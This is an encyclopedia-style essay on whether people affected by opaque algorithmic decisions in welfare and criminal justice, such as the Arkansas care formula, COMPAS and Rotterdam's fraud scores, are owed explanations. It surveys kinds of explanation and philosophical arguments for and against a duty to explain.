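# Whether opaque automated decisions in welfare and criminal justice must be explained to the people they affect

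## What makes a decision opaque and what an explanation is

Public authorities use formulas, risk scores and machine-learning models (programs that derive their rules from statistics on past cases) to set people's benefits, select claimants for fraud checks and estimate how likely a defendant or prisoner is to offend again. Those affected often cannot find out why they got their result. Whether the state owes them an explanation, and of what kind, is disputed in administrative law, criminal procedure, philosophy and computer science.

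Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy, had 56 hours of home care a week until 2016, when an assessor typed her answers into a computer and told her she would now get 32. Her condition had not improved, and she said the assessor could not make sense of the cut either. Arkansas had just replaced its nurses' judgement with a formula. It took a lawsuit to discover that the software vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, an error that lowered the hours of hundreds of people, according to The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020).

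In July 2016 a New York parole board denied Glenn Rodríguez release, citing his high score for prison misconduct on COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool. He had served twenty-six years for his part in a fatal robbery when he was sixteen, and had no disciplinary infractions in the last ten. The lawyer Rebecca Wexler told his story in Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017). Rodríguez knew that an evaluator had ticked the wrong box on question 19, which asks whether the prisoner appears to have notable disciplinary issues. He could not tell whether the error mattered, because the seller, Northpointe, treats the weights as a trade secret. So he compared results with other prisoners and learned that one man's score had fallen from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale when staff changed that one answer. Nobody corrected Rodríguez's score, though the board paroled him the following January.

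Dobbs could not have known what to look for, while Rodríguez knew exactly which fact was wrong but still needed luck to show that the error mattered.

### Where the opacity comes from

A decision is opaque when the person it affects cannot learn the reasons for it. In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell traced opacity to deliberate secrecy by companies or states, to technical illiteracy, and to the character and scale of machine learning. Decisions by public bodies can also be opaque because nobody wrote the reasons down or passed them on.

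Secrecy can hide how a system works or that it exists at all (Selbst and Barocas, 2018, *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*). Systems are usually kept secret for commercial reasons, as with COMPAS, or to stop people from evading them. A tax office that published its audit triggers, for example, would help evaders avoid them. A secret model may still be easy to understand. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that COMPAS's documentation suggests people could follow the model if the company released it. A court order could therefore remove that opacity without any new mathematics.

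Complexity can also make a decision opaque. A modern model may contain millions of interacting variables, and a claimant would learn nothing from a full list of them. In a 2017 Princeton CITP blog post, *What does it mean to ask for an “explainable” algorithm?*, Ed Felten argued that this problem is smaller than it looks. Anyone who holds the system can always rerun it with one fact changed, he wrote, so complexity obscures only how the system works overall, never what would have altered one person's result. A reader objected that some models respond erratically, so knowing the result for an extra $500 or $1,000 of income need not reveal the result for $501. Both points seem right. What-if questions always have answers, but those answers may not give a person a rule to plan around.

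A model can also be completely readable and still make no sense. In Felten's example, a lender scores applicants on the colour of their socks because sock colour predicts default. Selbst and Barocas call such rules nonintuitive, and argue that describing the rule does not answer an applicant's complaint, because the applicant wants to know why the rule is what it is.

A decision can also be opaque simply because the authority doesn't tell people how it was made. The Arkansas formula was a sort of flowchart, about twenty pages long in print, and claimants learned of it only through litigation. Even a short sum is opaque to someone who sees only the total. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what decision records must preserve, adds that nobody can contest a rule or an input that the authority never recorded. Where silence is the problem, the authority can fix it by recording the grounds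 for each decision and sending them to the person affected.

### What part the system plays

Some systems make the decision themselves, some give a score to an official who decides, and some only select people for investigation. *Explaining algorithms and automation*, a guide for lawyers by Reuben Binns, uses a visa application that a computer assesses and approves as an example of full automation, and a risk score shown to a parole officer as an example of decision support. The distinction is less firm than these examples suggest, because officials may rely too heavily on a score or ignore it, and an automated first step can determine which official sees a case and therefore how much care it gets.

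In Rotterdam, even a flawless explanation of a welfare recipient's risk score could fail to explain why the city investigated them. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city gave each of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients a fraud-risk score built from 315 factors, and it investigated around a thousand people a year based on these scores. City officials say that human staff always decided whether to remove benefits. *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), an investigation by WIRED and Lighthouse Reports carried by the Pulitzer Center, reports that outside auditors found residents could not tell whether the model had flagged them. One man who had cleared his name in court asked the city for his file. His score put him in the top 15 percent for risk, but the city had picked him for investigation in a sweep of single men.

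### Kinds of explanation

The least an authority can give is notice that it has used an automated system to make a decision about someone. A rule-level explanation sets out how the system works for everyone, including its inputs, weights and thresholds. A case-specific explanation states which facts about this person produced this result. In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) call the last two model-based and subject-based explanations. They point to a 2017 French decree that combines elements of both, because it requires disclosure of the weightings as applied to the person's own situation.

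A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the result to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender that refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them with £45,000. A program finds such a statement by searching for the smallest change to the person's data that changes the model's result, so nobody has to understand or publish the model. Wachter and colleagues hoped that these statements would help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time.

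Later researchers doubt that one statement can do all of that. Many counterfactuals are true of the same decision. A person who wants to change the outcome needs counterfactuals about things she can alter, such as her savings, but the ones that would help her challenge it tend to concern things she cannot, such as race or age. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, conclude that no single counterfactual will serve both purposes, and warn that an institution free to choose among them may choose the ones that suit its own interests.

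In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) raise a harder objection, which is that a counterfactual gives weak grounds for overturning a decision. It may show that an almost identical applicant would have got the loan. But even if like cases ought to be treated alike, this shows only that one of the two results is wrong, and it may be the other applicant's. They find stronger grounds in proof that the authority held wrong facts and that the correct ones reverse the result, in disagreement among equally good models about the same person, and in relevant evidence that the model never took in. To use the first of these, people need to see the data held on them and try corrected values in the model. Rodríguez carried out an informal version of that test by comparing score sheets.

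Campaigners sometimes ask for the source code, the text of the program. Few claimants could read it, and if a model learned its weights from data, the code reveals little without them. But an expert can use the code to check whether the program does what the authority believes it does. In Arkansas the error was in the vendor's implementation, so an accurate statement of the official rule would not have revealed it.

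A justification differs from all of these because it gives reasons why a decision is lawful or right, whereas an explanation describes what caused it. Lawyers conflate the two, as Felten observed. A judge asked to explain a sentence will justify it, even if the judge's painful knee affected its length. The two are easier to distinguish with a computer program, because someone can know every step from the data to the score and still have no reason to think that anyone should lose a benefit because of it.

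### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

An authority that wants to explain a model's results can go about it in two ways. It can use an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow from the inputs to the result. Rudin's example fits in a sentence: predict arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors; otherwise predict no arrest. An algorithm found those rules in data from Florida, and the model is its own explanation. (Whether such models give up accuracy is a separate dispute.)

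The authority can instead keep an opaque model and use a second method to explain its results afterwards, which is called post hoc explanation. LIME, a common technique of this kind, feeds the model many slightly altered versions of a person's data and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs. The weights serve as the reasons for the result.

The sum is a different model from the one it is meant to explain. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the system did, and a second model can reproduce the first model's results from different inputs. Rudin imagines a reoffending model that uses age and criminal history but not race. Because both inputs correlate with race, a second model could predict the first model's results quite well from race. An explanation based on the second model would then be that the first rated a defendant a risk because he is black, which is false as an account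 of the calculation. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted its own formula, which included race, to COMPAS scores and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Even if she is right, COMPAS may still be unfair to black defendants, because a model that doesn't use race can do harm through inputs that correlate with it.

Rudin also argues that an explanation model that agrees with the original 90 percent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that nobody can therefore trust it. The race example suggests that even the 90 percent figure overstates how well such methods explain the original, because two models can produce the same results for different reasons. Counterfactuals avoid this problem when they come from running the original model, because they then describe its actual behavior, though only a small part of it.

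### An invented example

The city, the score and the claimant in this example are invented. The city scores everyone who receives housing benefit and suspends payment, pending an investigation, at 10 points or more. Ms Vega's file looks like this:

| Input | Weight | Her record | Her points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late income reports, past 12 months | 3 each | 2 | 6 |
| Changes of address, past 24 months | 2 each | 1 | 2 |
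| Any income from self-employment | 4 | yes | 4 |

Her score is (3 × 2) + (2 × 1) + 4 = 12, and her payments stop. But she filed one of the two reports on time, and a clerk entered the wrong date. With the right date, she would have had 9 points and kept her benefit.

| Kind | What Ms Vega would receive | What she can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | "We have suspended your benefit. We used an automated scoring system." | Ask questions and lodge an appeal in time, without knowing what to put in it |
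| Rule-level | The three inputs, their weights and the threshold of 10 | Attack the rule, for instance the 4 points for self-employment |
| Case-specific | "You have 12 points: 6 for late reports in March and June, 2 for one move, 4 for self-employment." | Correct a fact: she has the receipt for June |
| Counterfactual | "With one late report instead of two, you would have had 9 points and kept your benefit." | Change her behaviour, or show that the wrong date decided the matter |
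| Source code | The program that adds up the points | Have an expert check that it applies the published weights |
| Justification | "The regulations allow suspension on reasonable suspicion, and a score of 10 meets that test." | Appeal on the law: does it? |

With the rule and her own entries, Ms Vega could work out every counterfactual herself. She would find that her move added 2 points but did not change the outcome, since without it she would still have had 10. She would also find that without self-employment she would have had 8 points, a counterfactual as true as the one in the table. If the city sent her only this second counterfactual, she might give up her work and never learn about the wrong date.

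Suppose the city instead used a large opaque model with a post hoc explanation. If self-employed claimants cluster near the harbour, the explanation might give her postcode as the main reason, and her appeal would then dispute a factor the model never used. If the score had only flagged her for an officer, who then stopped the payments, everything in the table except the notice and the justification would explain only the flag, and she would still need the officer's reasons.

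### The factual claims in dispute

Part of the quarrel is moral, about what a state owes the people it governs. Much of the rest hangs on claims that evidence can support or undermine:

- Explanations help people to find and correct errors. Ms Vega's case-specific letter would do so. Edwards and Veale doubt that many real people would get as far, because few use the data-access rights they already have, and they fear a "transparency fallacy" in which a right gives the illusion of a remedy.
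- Explanations raise legitimacy, in the sense that people accept decisions more readily when they know the grounds. Wachter and colleagues expect explanations to build trust. An explanation that exposes a bad rule might well do the reverse.
- A duty to explain reduces accuracy, because it pushes authorities away from complex models that predict better. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth for most data that come as tables of meaningful facts.
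- Explanations invite gaming, meaning that people change or misreport facts to get a better result from a known rule. Much depends on the input. Anyone can buy different socks, whereas a claimant who starts filing her reports on time has done what the city wanted.
- Explanations cost too much, in officials' time, in computing or in lost trade secrets. A single counterfactual is cheap to produce. Huang and Grote point out that the number needed to rule out discrimination grows exponentially with the number of suspect features, because a decision may turn on two of them together and on neither alone. With ten yes-or-no features there are 1,023 combinations to test.

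## Philosophical arguments for a duty to explain

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that the state owes people explanations, a duty that wouldn't follow merely from explanations being useful. She adopts T. M. Scanlon's view that rights limit the discretion of people and institutions to prevent the unacceptable results of leaving it unchecked. Such a limit must protect a weighty interest that many people share and that something threatens, and must protect it better than the alternatives would. Its burdens must also be ones that nobody could reasonably reject, including the officials who would have to do the explaining.

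One reason to call explanation a right is that someone with a right can object even if the system does better overall. Kate Vredenburgh said in a 2020 Stanford HAI interview (*HAI Fellow Kate Vredenburgh*) that a cost-benefit analysis that ignores the moral importance of explanations might just endorse current practice.

### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh calls this interest informed self-advocacy and introduces it through Kafka's *The Trial*. Officers arrest Josef K. without telling him the charge, and a year later the authorities execute him. He could not obey rules that nobody had told him or answer an accusation he had never heard. Vredenburgh identifies three abilities that he lacked and that people need: to put their interests to those who make the rules (representation), to plan their conduct around the rules (agency), and to get mistakes and unfairness put right (accountability).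 Agency depends on accountability, because planning years ahead makes sense only for someone who expects to be able to correct errors along the way.

She thinks this interest is weighty in institutions that are hierarchical and non-voluntary, so not every organisation owes people explanations. In a hierarchy, some people make rules and impose sanctions on others, and knowledge of how the institution works is spread among many officials. An institution is non-voluntary if people cannot escape its power, or if it distributes goods too important to go without. Welfare offices and criminal courts clearly meet both conditions. They also tend to be opaque, because powerful officials can withhold information and a complicated organisation is hard to understand even when nobody is hiding anything. An office of clerks who never state their rules also violates the right, even if it uses no computers.

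Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations and not only evidence of wrongdoing, though evidence alone would be easier to provide, because laypeople can't tell whether a factor is objectionable unless they know why the decision-maker thinks it relevant. Vredenburgh's example is Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and failed to get any of the low-skill jobs he applied for in 2012 and 2013. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint with the federal employment regulator. If his father had not been a lawyer, Behm would have had the same evidence but probably would not have recognised it as evidence.

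So she requires decision-makers to state the rules they apply and the main reasons for them, which serves representation and accountability. To exercise agency, people need to know what conduct generally brings about the outcomes the rules reward, such as what tends to make borrowers repay. These are generalisations about people, whereas the counterfactuals of Wachter and colleagues describe a model. A borrower who acts on these generalisations becomes more likely to repay, rather than just looking better to the lender.

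### The cost condition

Vredenburgh expects critics to object that explaining decisions is too burdensome. A simple explanation may leave out what matters, and a detailed one may be useless to anybody who can't afford an expert. Tailoring explanations to each person would solve that, but authorities would have to gather extensive data about everyone and document every decision in detail. She proposes that authorities explain only the high-level rules and that people get free experts to help them use those rules. When Indiana automated its welfare eligibility checks, claimants received denials for "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker they could call to find out which signature was missing. An expert who sees many such cases can also notice patterns that a single claimant could not.

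As evidence that the burden is tolerable, she cites duties that decision-makers already have, including constitutional due process, British guidance on workplace discipline, and the American rule that lenders must give their principal reasons for refusing credit. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the US consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance against using complexity as an excuse in May 2025, but the statutory duty remained. Lenders continue to operate under this duty, which suggests that they can afford it, but this is little evidence that the reasons help anyone. Giving every claimant a free expert would also cost far more than sending a letter.

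High-level rules are enough to let people challenge some mistakes, but not all. Vredenburgh gives the example of Robodebt, the Australian scheme that spread people's annual income evenly over the year's fortnights and so raised false welfare debts against those with irregular work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could dispute their debts without learning anything further about their own cases, because the method was simple arithmetic and they knew when they had earned their money. Similarly, Glenn Rodríguez knew his answers and lacked only the weights. In the invented example, however, Ms Vega could tell from the published rule that the city had got something wrong, but not that the mistake was in June. If accountability means getting mistakes corrected, it requires a case-specific explanation wherever the mistake may lie in the record. This needn't be expensive, because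 the city already holds the entries and only has to send them.

Vredenburgh would let an authority keep a complex algorithm and explain it afterwards through a simpler model. But she also holds that false explanations are useless or harmful, and the simpler model can give false reasons, as in Rudin's example of race and reoffending. Vredenburgh concedes that some systems may be impossible to summarize accurately. For those systems, her answer depends on the stakes and on what the system distributes. Where it distributes serious harms or entitlements, she would forbid opaque procedures that leave people unable to learn how to conform to the rules. Where it distributes benefits such as jobs, she would accept vaguer explanations, because fair competition requires only that the competitors be equally well informed. In welfare and criminal justice, her argument comes closer to banning opaque models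 than to letting authorities explain them afterwards.

A statutory benefit is an entitlement and a prison term is a harm, so the stricter standard covers both, and she mentions caseworkers and legal aid together. But her reasons don't apply equally well to both. Agency is a strong reason to publish the criminal law, because it is wrong to punish people who had no chance to obey it. But it is a weak reason to explain a risk score based on age and past convictions, since a defendant can't change them. Tammy Dobbs couldn't change her cerebral palsy either. In such cases, the argument for explanation rests almost entirely on accountability.

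The duty to explain extends to scores that only advise. One of Vredenburgh's main examples is IMPACT, a proprietary model that Washington, D.C. used from 2009 to rate teachers. Officials used the ratings as one input when deciding whom to fire. Teachers could find nobody to explain the model. As with any advisory score, they would also have needed the officials' reasons.

Elanor Taylor, in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023), adopts the same test for a right and doubts that explanation passes it. Someone refused a mortgage for lack of loan history wants to know why that history matters, for example whether it indicates responsible borrowing or merely correlates with wealth. This is a request for reasons, and Taylor thinks asking an automated system for its reasons is as misguided as asking a cloud why it rained. She adds that nobody may be able to identify what made the difference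 in a complex system, and that meeting the demand would subject banks, police forces and governments to scrutiny that nobody ever applied to bank managers. She proposes judging systems by their outcomes instead.

The best reply is that Vredenburgh puts the question to the institution. Somebody decided to use loan history and can say why. Taylor responds that institutions usually keep such reasons to themselves, but a law could make them talk. Her objection is stronger where nobody chose the factor and the model picked it out of the data, since the institution may then have nothing to offer except that it predicts. Judging by outcomes has gaps of its own. An audit might reveal that a city's score falls hard on the self-employed, and it would leave Ms Vega's date uncorrected. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect individual autonomy. (The philosophers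 Cordasco and Véliz challenge the appeal to self-advocacy itself.)

### What the public is owed

If an authority treated every claimant correctly but nobody outside it could check, Vredenburgh's argument implies that the claimants could still complain that they had no means of defending themselves. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Seth Lazar (2022) argues that everyone else could complain too.

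Lazar defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. Those who govern have power over people who have no such power over them, and this is in tension with individual liberty, equality between citizens and a community's control of its own affairs. Because good results don't remove this tension, officials must also use their power in the right way, which Lazar calls procedural legitimacy, and have the right to use it, which he calls authority. He argues that both require publicity, meaning that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether officials are governing properly.

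Lazar imagines a town that appoints a hundred litter constables by a secret computerised draw and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some rubbish. She is one of the constables, but neither of you can establish it, and Lazar doubts that her order gives you any reason to obey. The town tried to give her authority but failed because it appointed her in secret.

Citizens can't check how officials use a computer system unless somebody explains it, though they don't need the mathematics. Lazar thinks they should be told which rules the system applies, what data its makers trained it on, and whether it treats like cases alike. They should also learn whether a slightly different input, or an equally good model, would have reversed the result, and who made each choice on whose authority. These explanations matter more when officials use software, because software concentrates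 power. The head of Northpointe, which sells COMPAS, could tell the engineers to adopt a different notion of fairness, which would affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions.

Lazar holds that officials owe explanations first to the political community, but also to the people whom a system affects. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) slightly overstates this view by presenting the duty as one to the community that has nothing to do with individuals understanding their own results. Lazar asks only that officials be able to explain a decision when called upon, so his argument mostly supports explaining the system's rules. The case for explaining individual decisions grows with what each person stands to lose, and is stronger for a prison term than for a small benefit. The duty to explain the system doesn't shrink in the same way, because modest losses add up over thousands of claimants.

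Lazar's argument guarantees little to any one person, as his answer to the worry about gaming shows. If publishing the rules would help cheats, he says, officials can explain them to elected representatives in a secure setting, as an army might. That would meet the duty to the public, even though Ms Vega would still know nothing about June.

Another objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would choose a treatment that works over one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine is unusual because trials can test the treatment, and patients have grounds to trust doctors, whose interests largely match their own. When a judge detains a defendant because of a risk score, nobody can learn what that defendant would have done if released.

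In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk objects that a system can pass Lazar's tests and still be one that citizens ought to be able to reject. When Britain cancelled its A-levels, the exams that decide university places, during the pandemic, the government assigned grades by formula. Almost 40 percent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered most. Yet the education secretary had authorised the formula, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate on any legally protected ground. Pamuk argues that the public turned against the formula because it learned how the government's aims of holding down grade inflation and keeping to past averages had disadvantaged state schools. The head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned.

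Pamuk therefore asks for a justification of the whole system: why the government built it, what it optimises, and who gains and loses. Citizens would judge the answers by political as well as legal standards. Lazar can accept much of this. He too wants the value judgements in a system's design made public so that people can object to them. But he distinguishes whether power serves good ends from whether officials use it legitimately, so a legitimate scheme can still be a bad one. The episode nevertheless supports Pamuk's point that a list of inputs and weights would have given students little basis for objecting.

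Her example of a score that only advises comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff who take calls about possible child abuse see a risk score for each child and combine it with their own judgement when deciding whether to send an investigator. The county has been unusually open about the tool, but researchers still disagree about it. Its designers reported that it reduced racial bias, while other researchers found racial disparities in its predictions and found that staff had reduced their effect by distrusting the predictions. If the second group is right, explaining the score alone would mislead the public about how the county treats families. The argument from legitimacy covers advisory scores, but it requires an explanation of both the score and the staff's judgement.

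### Two accounts of contesting a decision

Vredenburgh and Lazar both want people to be able to challenge decisions. One reason is that challenges correct errors, and another is that hearing people out respects them, whether or not the result changes. The legal scholars Kaminski and Urban accept both reasons. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) quotes them on correcting errors and preventing unjust outcomes, and they have also described a right to contest as a form of respect for the individual.

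Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, consider two versions of each of these reasons and ask what they imply for litigants whose judges use AI. Among those concerned with errors, Richard Posner wants to minimise the combined cost of wrong decisions and the procedures that prevent them, so an explanation is worth giving only if it saves more than it costs. Ronald Dworkin thinks that people with the law on their side are entitled to win even if society is worse off, though he leaves it to democratic politics to decide how much to spend on accuracy. Among those concerned with respect, dignitarians hold that litigants must be able to take part in the decision because they are reasoning agents. Relational theorists say that people's self-respect depends on how institutions treat them, so judges should listen even when nothing a litigant says could change the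 outcome.

| Account | What contesting is for | Must the explanation be faithful? | Use a simpler model at a cost in accuracy? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posner | Preventing errors that cost more than the procedure | Yes, or litigants dispute the wrong factors | Only if society gains on balance |
| Dworkin | Getting the decision to which the law entitles a person | Yes, for the same reason | Not if wrong decisions become much more likely |
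| Dignitarian | Taking part as a reasoning agent | No, plausible reasons give people enough to debate | Little reason to |
| Relational | Being heard and treated as an equal | No, if people can understand it and it conveys fairness and care | Little reason to |

All four arguments support case-specific explanations, because a system's average performance gives a litigant little to say about her own case. They differ on whether an explanation must be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the system actually reached its decision. The dignitarian argument for tolerating unfaithful explanations is that litigants never see what really moved a judge either, and being able to dispute the reasons in the judgment is enough for them to participate.

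A post hoc explanation seems to differ from a judge's stated reasons in one important way, which is that it does not commit anyone to what it says. An appeal court that finds a judge's reasons bad can overturn the judgment. But if the city cites Ms Vega's postcode and she proves that it has the wrong one, her score does not change, because the postcode played no part in it. It is hard to see how debating such a factor respects her as a participant in the decision.

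Metikoš and van Domselaar make a related objection to what they call procedural fetishism. Officials could assure litigants that a discriminatory profiling system is unbiased, listen politely to their concerns, and leave everyone feeling better about an unjust result. Kaminski and Urban reply that procedural rights can be valuable without being a cure for everything. That is true, but it doesn't make a false explanation valuable. Metikoš and van Domselaar combine the two accounts. They keep the relational concern for real litigants, who have unequal money and skill, and insist on explanations that are case-specific and faithful, even if this sometimes means using a less accurate model.

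The error-correction account also has a weakness, which Edwards and Veale call the "transparency fallacy". If litigants and their lawyers can't find the errors, the account gives the state no reason to explain anything. One answer is that a shared system repeats its mistakes, so a single successful challenge can help many people, as the Arkansas lawsuit did. Another is to give people expert help, as Vredenburgh proposes. Whether either is enough is a factual question, and the main advantage of the dignity account is that it doesn't depend on the answer.

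Most AI in courts assists judges. Sweden, for instance, uses a tool called OxRec to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. Someone concerned with errors cares about a wrong score to the extent that it sways the judge, while a dignitarian cares about the judge's reasons for relying on it. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that using automated systems sometimes breaches duties of consideration, which concern both what decision-makers know and what they do. On that view, explaining a score to the judge may matter as much as explaining it to the defendant, since a judge who can't tell what the score reflects may be unable to give the defendant proper consideration.

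Stakes matter most on Posner's view. On that view, a minor traffic case might not merit an explanation, though small errors by a widely used system can add up to large losses. For Dworkin, a wrongful prison term is a graver moral harm than a wrongly refused benefit, but the claimant also has a right to the correct decision. The respect owed to a person doesn't depend on the sum in dispute. If anything, Metikoš and van Domselaar give a reason to do more for benefit claimants. They worry that courts will use AI mainly in welfare disputes, where the people who must find its errors have the least money to do so, while a large company facing a fraud investigation can hire lawyers and AI experts.

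## Philosophical arguments against a general duty

Most critics of a general duty to explain accept that explanations are sometimes useful. They object to making explanation a condition of using a system, because an authority might then have to give up a system that makes fewer mistakes than the alternatives.

### Reliability before explanation

In 2019 the philosopher Alex London argued against requiring explainable AI, partly because medicine has long used treatments that work for unknown reasons. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu point out in *Justifiability and AI* (2026), for example, that patients take paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. London argued that where doctors don't understand the underlying causes, preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one harms patients, because some diseases go undiagnosed and some people undergo needless tests. In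 *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026), Buijsman discusses London together with other philosophers who judge AI systems by their reliability.

Durán and Jongsma hold that a doctor is justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose if a reliable program calculated it, even if nobody can explain how. The program must score well in tests, and its results must also be of a kind that experts would accept as a sign of what the doctor or official wants to know. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail the second requirement, however well it scored, because experts know that the shape of a face does not indicate criminality.

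Krishnan examines the reasons people give for wanting interpretable systems and argues that testing for reliability or fairness addresses most of them. If a system is reliable, an official has grounds for relying on its results. Anyone worried about discrimination can compare the results for different groups, and developers can correct a bias without understanding the model. An official who has to combine the result with her own judgement needs to know only which features the system considered.

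Buijsman thinks these arguments all implicitly rest on an idea he takes from John Rawls, that a procedure is just if it reaches the right outcome often enough. Criminal trials convict some innocent people, but even a wrong verdict is justified if the court followed a just procedure. The example also supports the case for a duty to explain. Trials are as accurate as they are partly because defendants hear the evidence against them, have lawyers who can challenge it, and can appeal. These safeguards would be of little use to a defendant who could not learn the grounds of the case.

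London's argument applies only where nobody knows the causes, so it doesn't cover whether a claimant qualifies for housing benefit. Legislators wrote the conditions for that, and an authority that can't say which one the claimant failed can't show that it applied the law. Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend is closer to diagnosis, since nobody has a complete theory of reoffending either. But doctors can often find out later whether a patient had the disease, whereas, as Lazar observed, nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the law professor Aziz Huq writes that critics of risk tools also object that there is no good measure of a propensity to violence for the tools to predict.

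Medicine also differs because a patient who accepts an accurate but unexplained diagnosis both risks a mistake and benefits from the accuracy. When a city replaces a simple fraud score with a more accurate opaque one, much of the gain goes to taxpayers, while the harm falls on the honest claimants it still investigates, who can no longer find out why. Honest claimants might accept this if the new score flagged far fewer of them. But the argument also assumes that explainable systems are less accurate, and the studies Buijsman cites found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

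### Officials are opaque too

A defendant who can't find out why a program rated her dangerous may not learn much more about why a judge did. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues suspect that people hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent humans are.

Much of the evidence that Zerilli and colleagues cite concerns judges. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, and they review a judge's discretion only within narrow limits. A judge may decide what outcome is fair and then search the precedents for a way to justify it. Even a sentencing judge who states how much weight she gave to each factor in the statute can't show how she arrived at the weights. Zerilli and colleagues also cite a review of psychological research which found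 that prejudicial publicity affects judges much as it affects jurors, despite their efforts to be impartial. Young (2022) reports that the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think we demand more of algorithms than of people because we wrongly believe that we understand how humans decide.

Zerilli and colleagues nevertheless want the law to include some right to explanation, but they dispute the form it should take. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which explains behaviour by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night, we say that she overspent last week and is saving for a house, without describing her neurons. Courts ask officials for reasons of this sort. For a machine, the nearest equivalents are the weight it gave to each factor and the changes that would have altered the result. Zerilli and colleagues therefore object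 to a 2018 House of Lords committee report that opposed deploying any system with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation", even if that delayed the use of neural networks.

This leaves much of the duty to explain intact. Ms Vega, the claimant in the invented example, could still demand her points and a counterfactual. But Zerilli and colleagues would accept weights estimated by a second model, and Rudin showed that such a model may rely on different inputs from the first. Their appeal to consistency also doesn't settle which standard to apply. If judges and machines are equally opaque, the law could require more of judges, and Vredenburgh's right to an explanation already covers an office of clerks who never state their rules.

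Defenders of a stricter standard for machines point out that people can inspect and redesign them. *Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) gives the example of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max whose crash killed 189 people. Its stabilising system relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the system pushed the nose down. Investigators needed to know how engineers had designed the system, and saying that it "believed" the plane was climbing would have been true but useless. We often can't explain human errors this way because we know too little about how the brain produces beliefs and intentions, and we can't rewire it afterwards. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that our greater control over machines makes us more responsible for what they do, so we should hold them to a higher standard unless the drawbacks are too great. They also mention,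 without developing the point, that people have a right to privacy which limits how far others may probe their minds.

Their argument fits the Arkansas care formula well, because the error there was in the software. But it mainly supports letting experts inspect a system, which helps a claimant only if her own expert can do so or if the authority's experts report what they find.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that machines may be no more opaque than people but denies that this makes them equally acceptable. Human minds are at least opaque in similar ways, and we have long experience of how they go wrong. Machine-learning systems are built from different data for different goals, so they may discriminate in new ways while producing plausible reasons that hide it. Hill's most dramatic case, an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, is remote from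 a benefit office, but unfamiliar mistakes do happen there. A nurse assessing Tammy Dobbs would hardly have overlooked her cerebral palsy, whereas the Arkansas software mishandled that condition for everyone who had it. The argument is weaker for a published formula or points score, which is stable and which anyone can examine, than for a model that learned its rules from data.

### Explanations that may not exist

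Even if claimants and defendants deserve explanations, the ones they want may be impossible to get. Elanor Taylor, in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, thinks that explaining a result means naming factors without which it would have been different, in as much detail as the person asking needs. Suppose YouTube recommends a conspiracy video because it resembles others you watched. That explanation is enough if you only want fewer such videos. But to judge whether the site is harming society, you would also need to know why the resemblance counts, which may be that people who watch conspiracy videos are especially likely to keep watching. Taylor argues that such facts may be inaccessible in a complex model. An explanation that exists only in principle is not enough, since people need one they can use.

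Part of this difficulty is smaller here because, as Felten noted, whoever holds a risk model can test whether an entry affected the result. The test will not show why the entry should count. If the model raises a defendant's score because he has moved house often, the only available explanation may be that people in the data who moved often were arrested more often. Once he knows this, he can ask a court whether the correlation is a good enough reason to keep him in prison.

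The mismatch may go deeper in law. *An Uninterpretable Right*, a paper on the European Union's explanation rights, argues that these rights are reassuring but misleading because legal reasoning is fundamentally different from the way machines reach results. That is a good argument against treating a model's statistics as legal reasons, but it doesn't excuse an official who relies on them from giving legal reasons of her own.

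An authority might use a language model to supply the missing reasons. The model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, so it can produce a fluent letter about almost any decision, even if it has no information about what decided the case. A Canadian bill of 2022 proposed to require the "reasons or principal factors" behind a prediction, but Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone can extract these from a large language model.

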